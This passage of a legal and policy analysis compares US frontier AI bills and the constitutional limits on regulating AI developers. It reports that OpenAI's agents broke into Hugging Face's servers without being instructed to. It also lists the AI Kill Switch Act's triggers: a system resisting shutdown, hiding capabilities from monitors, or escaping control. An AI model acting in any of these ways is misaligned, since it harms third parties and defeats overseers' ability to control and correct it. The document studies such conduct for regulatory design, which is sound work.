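Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. ARI welcomed it with reservations in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

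On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a different version. It would displace only weaker state laws, whereas the July bill would block all new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Developers would face new disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

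Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January expire, and Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, so her version may soon matter more than the July text.

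### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- It offers that system to others, for example through a hosted service.
- It earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

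If a court read "such technology" to mean the particular model, every new model would be exempt until the year after it earned $500 million, so the most capable models would usually be exempt when they were newest. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill directs it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year.

The department could order a shutdown only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred". Four kinds of event count, as long as they happen outside structured testing:

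- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control by pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

This trigger is both too easy and too hard to meet. The department could act against a model that had concealed something trivial from a monitoring tool, although the bill requires a proportionate response. But the department could not act on a laboratory test showing that a model on sale can design a dangerous virus, because nothing has happened yet.

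An order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would be denied if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

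After an incident, an order can include cutting off users whom the Secretary considers likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. Terms of service prohibit a lot of lawful behaviour, so an official who disliked an organisation could probably find a clause it might break. Limiting this power to users connected with the incident would prevent this.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

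The sponsors introduced the bill just after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, which may explain why the bill attracted attention. The breach does not explain the bill's wording, because the text is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face revealed the break-in.

The agents were pursuing a goal OpenAI did not intend, which fits the bill's description of losing control. But OpenAI could argue that the episode was part of "structured testing" and therefore excluded. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's servers are no longer in one. That is the better reading of the definition, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI might still win.

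OpenAI could also point out that it had not released one of the models involved. The department could widen the definition of covered technology by rule to include unreleased models, but it could not change the definition of an incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing. A sensible amendment would keep that exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test and drop it once a system affects anyone outside.

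### ARI's rising standards

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint, would give a regulator the power that the FRONTIER Act leaves in doubt. A developer would need a safety framework that meets federal standards if it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would check whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. Private verifiers could help later if enough good ones appeared. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

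The regulator would set standards for five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control and other dangers from autonomous systems

The regulator would update the standards on a fixed cycle and could add areas but not remove any. Each update would have to keep the public's margin of safety at least as large as in the previous cycle. The regulator could still relax a technical rule if better science made it unnecessary.

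This would stop developers from weakening their promises when a rival gets ahead, which the state laws allow if they publish a justification. It would also make mistakes harder to undo. Suppose a required filter blocks hospital security staff far more often than attackers. Removing it might improve safety overall, but the developer would have to show that no margin had shrunk, and there is no agreed way to measure such margins. A regulator may also hesitate to raise a standard if it cannot easily lower it again. Most of the benefit would remain if the regulator could lower a standard after publishing its evidence, with a long delay before the change took effect.

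### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. This is a change from 2025. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws under an arrangement in which developers would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. In July, Anthropic proposed that the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, much as California's law now requires, but its proposal included no power to stop a model.

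Since its dispute with the Commerce Department, Anthropic has supported a statutory power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is fair. The FRONTIER Act's final orders come fairly close to this, but its provisional orders do not. Developers know better than anyone which procedures are workable, so their views on deadlines and evidence are useful. Their views on how dangerous a model must be before an official may act are less reliable, because every company would prefer a high threshold.

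### Comparing the stop powers

| | FRONTIER Act: provisional order | FRONTIER Act: final order | AI Kill Switch Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | Senior officials named in the statute, then a court |
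| Evidence required | Preliminary determination | Written finding with facts and reasons | A determination that the incident occurred | Substantial evidence, if the order is to last |
| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable | No limit | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court |
| Court review | None until a final order, except on constitutional grounds | If the developer sues | If the developer petitions within 60 days | The government must ask a court to extend the order |

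### An order under the 72-hour design

Suppose Congress enacts ARI's version and gives the power to the Commerce Secretary. Suppose also that government examiners find a prompt that makes a model already on sale write working attacks on the software that controls water utilities.

- **Hour 0, Monday, 9 a.m.** The Secretary signs an order suspending the model's coding tools. It takes effect immediately.
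- **Hour 3.** The developer switches the tools off for everyone, including hospitals that use them to check their own networks.
- **Hour 20.** The developer confirms that the prompt works in 9 of 100 attempts and offers a new filter.
- **Hour 44.** The examiners try the prompt 100 times against the filter. It works once.
- **Hour 60.** The examiners start rewording the prompt, and some versions get through. The Secretary decides to keep the order.
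- **Hour 71, Thursday, 8 a.m.** Government lawyers file the test results in court and ask for an extension. If they had not filed by 9 a.m., the developer could have switched the tools back on.

The government has 72 hours to produce a case, but the suspension may last longer because the order then stays in force while the court considers it on an expedited timetable. In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. That can be less than proof that the conclusion is more likely than not, so the government could win even if experts were evenly split.

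ARI would also make the order lapse if the court had not ruled within a fixed period, but it does not say how long that period should be. Two weeks would be reasonable, but sixty days would bring back much of the problem with the FRONTIER Act.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the same order could stay in force until the middle of the seventh week without a judge considering the evidence. The department could not issue the order under the Kill Switch Act, because the examiners found the prompt in a test and nobody had attacked a utility.

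### Acting too late or acting for the wrong reasons

A regulator that waits for harm may act too late to contain it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, for example, no order can retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. This is a good reason to reject the Kill Switch Act's trigger and let officials act on evidence of danger.

Officials should be able to order a suspension for a few days on a suspicion, but they should need a much stronger case to continue it for weeks. Suppose a suspension costs a developer and its customers $50 million a day and might prevent a $10 billion attack. A three-day suspension would cost $150 million, so it would be worth it if it had more than a 1.5% chance of preventing the attack. A 45-day suspension would cost $2.25 billion, so the chance would have to exceed 22.5%. ARI's design roughly follows this logic, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows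 45 days on a preliminary determination.

The danger of political misuse also grows with time, because a company losing money every day will agree to a lot, as Anthropic's commitments in June suggest. If the Secretary has to show a judge evidence within days, there is less time to bargain, and a Secretary with a purely political motive may have no evidence to show.

ARI's design has two weaknesses of its own. It doesn't forbid repeated 72-hour orders on the same facts, so an official could time several to spoil a product launch. Congress could fix this by copying the FRONTIER Act's ban on repeat orders. More seriously, ARI wants safety frameworks to provide that development or deployment should halt when anyone disputes whether a safeguard is adequate, and stay halted until the dispute is resolved. If an official's doubts were enough to start a dispute, the regulator could stop a model indefinitely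 without using the emergency power or going to court. The same 72-hour limit should apply to any halt the government begins.

No emergency power would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because it ended a week before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. A report under the FRONTIER Act would probably have been due around 23 July, and one under the Kill Switch Act around 4 August. Examiners with regular access to OpenAI's tests might have asked in June why nobody was monitoring those tests. Congress can make a regulator faster by giving it inspectors and early reports, without making its orders last longer or weakening court review.

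## Which rights limit what a regulator may demand?

A frontier developer can raise different constitutional objections to inspections, reports and emergency orders. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, the Fourth restricts searches, and the Fifth and Fourteenth require fair procedure and compensation for property the government takes. To justify limiting some of these rights, the government needs much better evidence than it would under rational-basis review.

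In 2025, Mark and Scher examined whether several of these rights would prevent a government from requiring approval before a model's release or classifying AI research as secret. They concluded that the Constitution affects how a legislature should design such measures but does not rule them out. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, but the conclusion still seems right for release approval. It is doubtful for classifying research.

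### Code, weights and answers

A restriction on a model raises a free speech problem only if it restricts speech. Courts might treat the engineers' source code, the model's weights or its answers as speech.

Source code has the best claim to First Amendment protection. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, but US export rules required him to get a licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The two judges expressed no view on object code, the compiled version that a computer runs. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. The opinion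 remains influential but is not binding precedent.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers discuss with each other, but not weights, whose trillions of parameters nobody discusses individually. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption rules, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as those rules did. The comparison is strongest for published weights, which researchers study, modify and write about, and weaker for a model like Claude Fable 5, whose weights customers never see.

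Courts have only begun to consider whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. In the *Garcia* case about a teenager's suicide, Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to treat a chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", WUFT (2025) reported. The mother's lawyers had cited a 1980s case in which a court denied free speech rights to a cat, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The free speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case settled before an appeals court could review her ruling. The issue has since come up in the Florida shooting litigation, where a victim's widow says the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Capriel (2026), *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting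 Suit*.

Developers rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a social media platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own rules. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* makes a similar argument about developers, who choose training data, fine-tune models and filter the models' answers. But the Court did not decide how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform still makes an expressive choice when it leaves the decision to an AI model. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose apparently protected platforms' decisions to block posts but not their decisions to recommend them. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes this distinction. If courts applied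 the distinction to chatbots, a model's refusals might have more protection than its answers.

Users have a better argument than developers or models do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, whatever rights its foreign authors had. Conway also let the chatbot company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) warns that the alternative is to let the government decide which answers AI may give. He is probably right, because a law forbidding chatbots to criticise the president would be much easier to defend if their answers were not speech.

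Courts will therefore probably protect most of what a model tells people, but not everything it does. For example, an agent that runs code on another company's server without permission is breaking in, even though it acts by generating text.

Free speech also limits how far a duty of care can cover bad advice. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable after two readers relied on its mushroom guide and needed liver transplants. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* uses the case to argue that broad liability would make developers remove useful information. But the court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which it treated as products and compared to a compass, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. A duty to secure and test a model is much less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a duty never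 to give wrong answers.

### Blocking a release

If a rule restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

Suppose Congress required approval before the release of any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. That rule would depend on what the model can do, so it is probably content-neutral. A rule against answering questions about pathogens is closer to a content restriction. A developer could also object that training a model to pass a safety test may change its answers on unrelated subjects, including politics. Mark and Scher take this objection seriously, but a side effect on speech does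 not usually make a rule content-based.

Precedent favours the government. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market, although about 170 million Americans used it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and gave weight to officials' predictions about national security.

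The government might win even under a stricter test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let it bar a group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations, even without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could cover models that help people make biological weapons, but they doubt that courts would accept the more abstract danger of losing control of AI.

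An approval requirement is also a prior restraint, because it stops speech in advance. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. The Supreme Court later held that content-neutral permit systems do not need all of these safeguards, though they still need clear standards and court review of refusals. Mark and Scher recommend that an AI statute set clear standards, require prompt decisions, allow court review and place the burden of proof on the government.

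The same safeguards matter for emergency orders. ARI's 72-hour design comes close to the *Freedman* rule. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order doesn't need a judge's approval, so it would be vulnerable if a court treated it as a restraint on speech. The free speech objection is fairly weak against approval decisions based on dangerous capabilities, somewhat stronger for published weights, and very strong if officials may consider the opinions a model expresses.

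### Keeping research secret

A ban on publishing AI research would face the strictest test in this area of law. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a history of the Vietnam War, even though the government had classified it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

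The best precedent for a ban on publication is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

If an official classified a new training method that a university team was about to publish, the university would probably win a court challenge. Mark and Scher note that the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do but lacked similar evidence about AI in 2025. The Hugging Face breach has since shown that AI agents can attack a real company without instructions to do so, but it does not show that publishing one particular training method would cause irreparable damage. A legislature could more easily restrict research that the government pays for, as a condition of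 the contract.

### Compelling a risk report

Requiring a company to publish something also restricts its speech. The most lenient test for such requirements comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which lets the government compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to its purpose and not unduly burdensome. In that case, a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might owe court costs. Other commercial disclosures usually face intermediate scrutiny, and compelled speech that is not commercial faces strict scrutiny.

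The Supreme Court narrowed the lenient test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required clinics that oppose abortion to tell patients about state-funded abortions, and the majority considered that subject controversial. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts have since rejected cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk at least as much as scientists disagreed about those chemicals.

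The Ninth Circuit has ruled on several laws requiring reports that resemble an AI risk report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California law that made social media companies explain how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The judges suggested that California could require a company to publish its existing moderation policies, but not its position on these political topics. In another 2024 case, the court blocked a requirement that online services report on how their products might harm children. California had promised to keep those reports confidential, but the judges did not accept that this made the First Amendment irrelevant.

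The closest precedent is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026. By two votes to one, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to disclose their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it held that the state probably could not make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, because such reports concern other people's conduct. It also ruled against mandatory reports on the financial risks of climate change. The judges considered these reports predictive, subjective and potentially ideological, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

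A large frontier developer could use both rulings against SB 53, which requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. These assessments are predictions about a disputed subject, and many concern what criminals might do with the model. California could reply that the developer chooses its own method and only has to summarise what it found, but the law weakens that reply by also requiring the developer to write a plan for making the assessments. The developer's objection is serious, and probably the strongest to any part of the existing state laws. But the *Sanchez* ruling is preliminary, and courts outside the western states do not have to follow it.

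Requirements to report facts are much safer from First Amendment challenges. xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires summaries of training data, including its sources, approximate size and whether it contains personal information. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny because the information helps customers compare models, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

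A regulator can avoid most of the compelled-speech problem by requiring developers to report facts and writing the opinion itself. It could require a developer to report that testers got past a model's safeguards in 9 of 100 attempts, then publish its own view of the danger. In NIFLA, the Supreme Court similarly suggested that California could run its own information campaign. But the regulator would need enough experts to interpret the results, and developers understand their own models better than it does.

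### Inspecting a laboratory

The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches covers businesses too. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an Idaho employer turned away an OSHA inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court held that the employer had the right to do so. However, the inspector could get a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing that OSHA had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

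Inspectors can enter "closely regulated" businesses without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard and found stolen vehicles and parts. The Supreme Court upheld the search under a three-part test:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without warrants must be necessary to serve that interest.
3. The statute must give owners some of a warrant's protection, by telling them that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

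Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a hotel must first have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The majority said the Court had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards.

Suppose a statute lets government examiners arrive unannounced at a developer's offices and read the logs of its hacking tests. The regulator could point out that the *Patel* majority found that running a hotel poses no significant danger to the public, whereas frontier models may be very dangerous. The developer could reply that states began regulating its industry only recently and that the exception for closely regulated industries is narrow, and it would have a reasonable chance of winning.

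Even so, this objection is only a minor obstacle, because the regulator rarely needs to act without warning. It could demand the logs in writing and give the developer two days to challenge the demand before a judge. The statute could forbid the developer to delete anything in the meantime, much as the *Patel* majority accepted that police could guard a hotel's register until the hearing.

### Taking in trade secrets

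Those logs may contain valuable secrets, such as how a developer trains its models or which attacks still get past its safeguards. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main case on what a regulator may do with such secrets. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data, which the agency could use when it considered rivals' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so disclosing or using them can be a taking that requires compensation.

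The result depended mostly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed protection for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and the agency would have to pay if it broke that guarantee. After 1978, companies could see from the law how the agency might use their data, and Monsanto accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell.

An AI regulator might collect every developer's safety tests and use the best ones to write an industry code of practice. If the statute disclosed this use before developers submitted their tests, *Monsanto* would strongly support the regulator. Developers would have a better claim over secrets they created before the law existed. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim from Monsanto partly because the government had long regulated pesticides, which is not true of frontier AI.

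A regulator takes a greater legal risk when it publishes what companies report. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. But in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report pricing information and lets the state publish trade secrets in the public interest. The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*, one question is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep such secrets. A broad ruling for the industry would make requirements for public AI reports harder to defend in court.

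The takings objection is weak against confidential reports but strong against forced publication of something as valuable as a model's weights. Even when a rule is a taking, the usual remedy is to pay the owner, not to cancel the programme. But compensation for a frontier model's weights could cost billions of dollars, so in practice the government would have to choose another measure.

### Suspending a model

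Due process generally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away someone's property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who lost his disability benefits, courts decide how much procedure is enough by weighing the importance of what the person would lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost and delay of the extra procedure.

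The government can act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago inspectors seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. But the hearing must come soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but ruled for the trainer because state law did not guarantee him a prompt one afterwards.

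A FRONTIER Act order against a model already on sale could cost the developer tens of millions of dollars a day, and officials are quite likely to make a mistake if they rely on one new jailbreak. Giving the developer a few hours to repeat the test could prevent that mistake and do little harm, unless someone is already using the jailbreak in an attack. The bill requires notice unless the danger is too urgent, so a court would probably let the order take effect. But if the Secretary took most of the 45 days allowed for a decision after a hearing, the developer could compare itself to the trainer. The objection is therefore weak against a brief emergency suspension but grows stronger every week without a decision.

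Due process protects only an interest to which a company has a legitimate claim. A developer that already sells a model almost certainly has such a claim, while one that only plans to train a model probably does not. Mark and Scher advise legislators to specify when the interest begins and to make licences expire, so that nobody acquires a permanent right to operate. They add that a regulator should document its reasons for treating one developer worse than similar ones, because the Constitution forbids irrational differences in treatment.

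A developer might also demand compensation for lost sales. The claim would probably fail, because the Supreme Court held in 2002 that even a 32-month building moratorium near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property that required compensation.

### Vague standards

Due process forbids laws so vague that people cannot tell what they prohibit, or that officials can enforce them however they like. Courts are strictest when a law is criminal or affects speech. They give ordinary business regulation more leeway, partly because companies can ask the regulator what a rule means.

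xAI argued that "high-level summary" was too vague, but Bernal thought the list of topics after the phrase probably made it clear enough. FIRE has a better target in a California law that tells chatbot operators to prevent "excessive praise or flattery" of minors. That law regulates speech, and people disagree about how much praise is excessive.

A statute that fined developers for releasing an "unacceptably dangerous" model would face a moderate vagueness objection. The objection would be much stronger if the statute imprisoned people on that standard alone. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem by reserving prison for people who wilfully defy an order, since the order specifies what they must stop doing. A duty of reasonable care is also unlikely to be too vague, because courts have long applied that standard.

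### Does the public have a right to protection?

Members of the public have much weaker constitutional rights against a government that fails to regulate. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin received repeated reports that a man was beating his young son, Joshua, but left the boy with him. The father then beat Joshua so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the county had not violated Joshua's right to due process. In the majority's view, the Constitution limits what the state may do to people but does not generally oblige it to protect them from one another.

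Courts make exceptions for people in state custody, and some also make them for dangers that officials themselves create. Neither exception would normally help the victims of an AI-assisted attack. If government testers found that a model could help someone make a deadly virus and their superiors did nothing, victims of an attack with that virus would probably have no constitutional claim.

In Europe, by contrast, Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including the United Kingdom, requires governments to take some steps to protect life. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated Article 2 and said that governments must regulate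 dangerous activities through measures such as licensing and supervision.

If a European government ignored a specific warning from its own testers and people died, their families could make a strong argument from this case. A general complaint that a country has no frontier AI law would be much weaker, because the court does not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on governments and lets them choose their methods. The right also tends to help people only after a disaster.

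An American legislature can create a similar duty by statute, but it must do so explicitly. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop the unapproved use of drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law unless Congress has given the agency guidelines to follow. An AI statute could say that the regulator "shall" investigate a credible report of catastrophic risk within 30 days and publish its reasons if it takes no action. People at risk could then ask a court to enforce the deadline, while the regulator would still decide whether to suspend the model.

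## How should power be divided between the states and the federal government?

Rights to free speech, due process and freedom from unreasonable searches limit both state and federal regulators. States also may not burden trade with other states too heavily, and valid federal laws override conflicting state laws. Congress has not yet passed a statute on frontier AI, so states still have most of their power to regulate it. The main dispute is over how much of that power Congress should take away.

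### While Congress is silent

Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The clearest rule under the dormant Commerce Clause is that a state may almost never favour its own businesses over those of other states. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey law that kept other states' rubbish out of its landfills. Frontier AI laws are fairly unlikely to break this rule. California's law, for example, covers every developer above its thresholds, including several based in California.

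Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona wanted cantaloupes grown there to carry its name, so it ordered a grower to pack them in the state. The grower already packed them in California, 31 miles away, and a new packing plant would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

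The Court made this test harder for businesses to use in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, or from their offspring. Nearly all of California's pork comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to rebuild their barns. The producers argued that California was controlling farms outside its borders, but all nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with such effects.

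The justices split 5–4 on the *Pike* test. Four justices in the majority thought the producers had not shown that the burden was substantial, since they could convert all their farms, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the burden was substantial, but did not believe judges could weigh it against a moral interest in how pigs live. Chief Justice John Roberts and three others would have let the case continue, partly because the law would raise costs by 9.2%. Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, so states cannot ignore it.

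### A model trained in another state

Suppose New York forbids anyone to offer a frontier model to New Yorkers until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards against helping to make biological weapons. A California developer with $10 billion in revenue trains its model in Texas, and the tests cost it $20 million, or 0.2% of its revenue. If the developer sued, New York would very probably win, because the rule does not discriminate against out-of-state developers and the cost is small compared with the benefit of a lower chance of mass death.

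New York would probably lose in court if it applied the rule to a developer with no customers or operations in the state. The *Ross* decision left room to challenge laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law that controlled what drug manufacturers charged wholesalers, even for sales made outside the state, if a Minnesotan eventually bought the drug.

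Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review, that developers cannot train a separate model for each state. A New York rule about training would therefore change the model that Texans use, though Texans cannot vote in New York. He also points out that the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act promised to protect people throughout the country and the world.

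Frazier concedes that the law on such effects is unsettled, but *Ross* is a bigger problem for him than he suggests. The Supreme Court upheld a California pork law there even though it affected pig farmers in states like Iowa, who also cannot vote in California. A sponsor's boast that a law will help people in other states does not show that the law regulates them.

A more careful argument comes from Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and could profit from lighter regulation. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, they argue that AI companies lack the choices pork producers had. A developer cannot write a safety plan for one state only, cannot reliably keep its model out of a state, and cannot pass costs on to users who pay nothing. They also doubt that paperwork makes models safer. If it doesn't, even a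 modest cost might be excessive.

The best reply is that most of these problems do not affect the companies the enacted laws mainly cover. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote in September 2025, before New York replaced its original bill. The heaviest duties now fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which have paying customers and lawyers. If such a company runs its model on its own servers, it can refuse customers with New York billing addresses, and a court could read the law as requiring only reasonable efforts. Using one safety plan everywhere may be cheaper, but some farmers also found it cheaper to convert every barn.

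Their argument about benefits is stronger, because none of the state laws sets a minimum level of safety. But publishing a plan costs a company of this size little, so the burden is unlikely to be *clearly* excessive.

The objection is strongest for models with published weights. Nobody can keep downloadable weights out of New York, so a New York ban on releasing a model could stop a Texan developer from publishing it anywhere. A court could well strike down such a ban, though a state could probably still require the developer to disclose its test results if the developer did some business there.

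Developers would also have a good case if state laws contradicted each other. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule that required curved mudguards on lorries, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. A developer would face a similar problem if one state required models to refuse certain questions and another required them to answer. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not conflict like this, because a developer can satisfy all three by writing the most detailed plan and meeting the earliest deadline that any of them requires.

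### When federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Federal law can displace state law, or preempt it, in three ways:

- **Express preemption:** Congress says in a statute which state laws it is displacing. A 1978 law bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services".
- **Conflict preemption:** A company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices.
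- **Field preemption:** Federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room. Nuclear safety is an example, though in 1983 the Court let California halt new nuclear plants for economic reasons.

In each case, the federal rule that displaces state law must come from an Act of Congress, a regulation that an Act authorises, or a treaty. An executive order only tells federal officials how to use powers they already have. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, therefore argues that an executive order cannot block state AI laws by itself. Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that opposes federal preemption, but his argument here is standard constitutional law.

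### Trump's order against state AI laws

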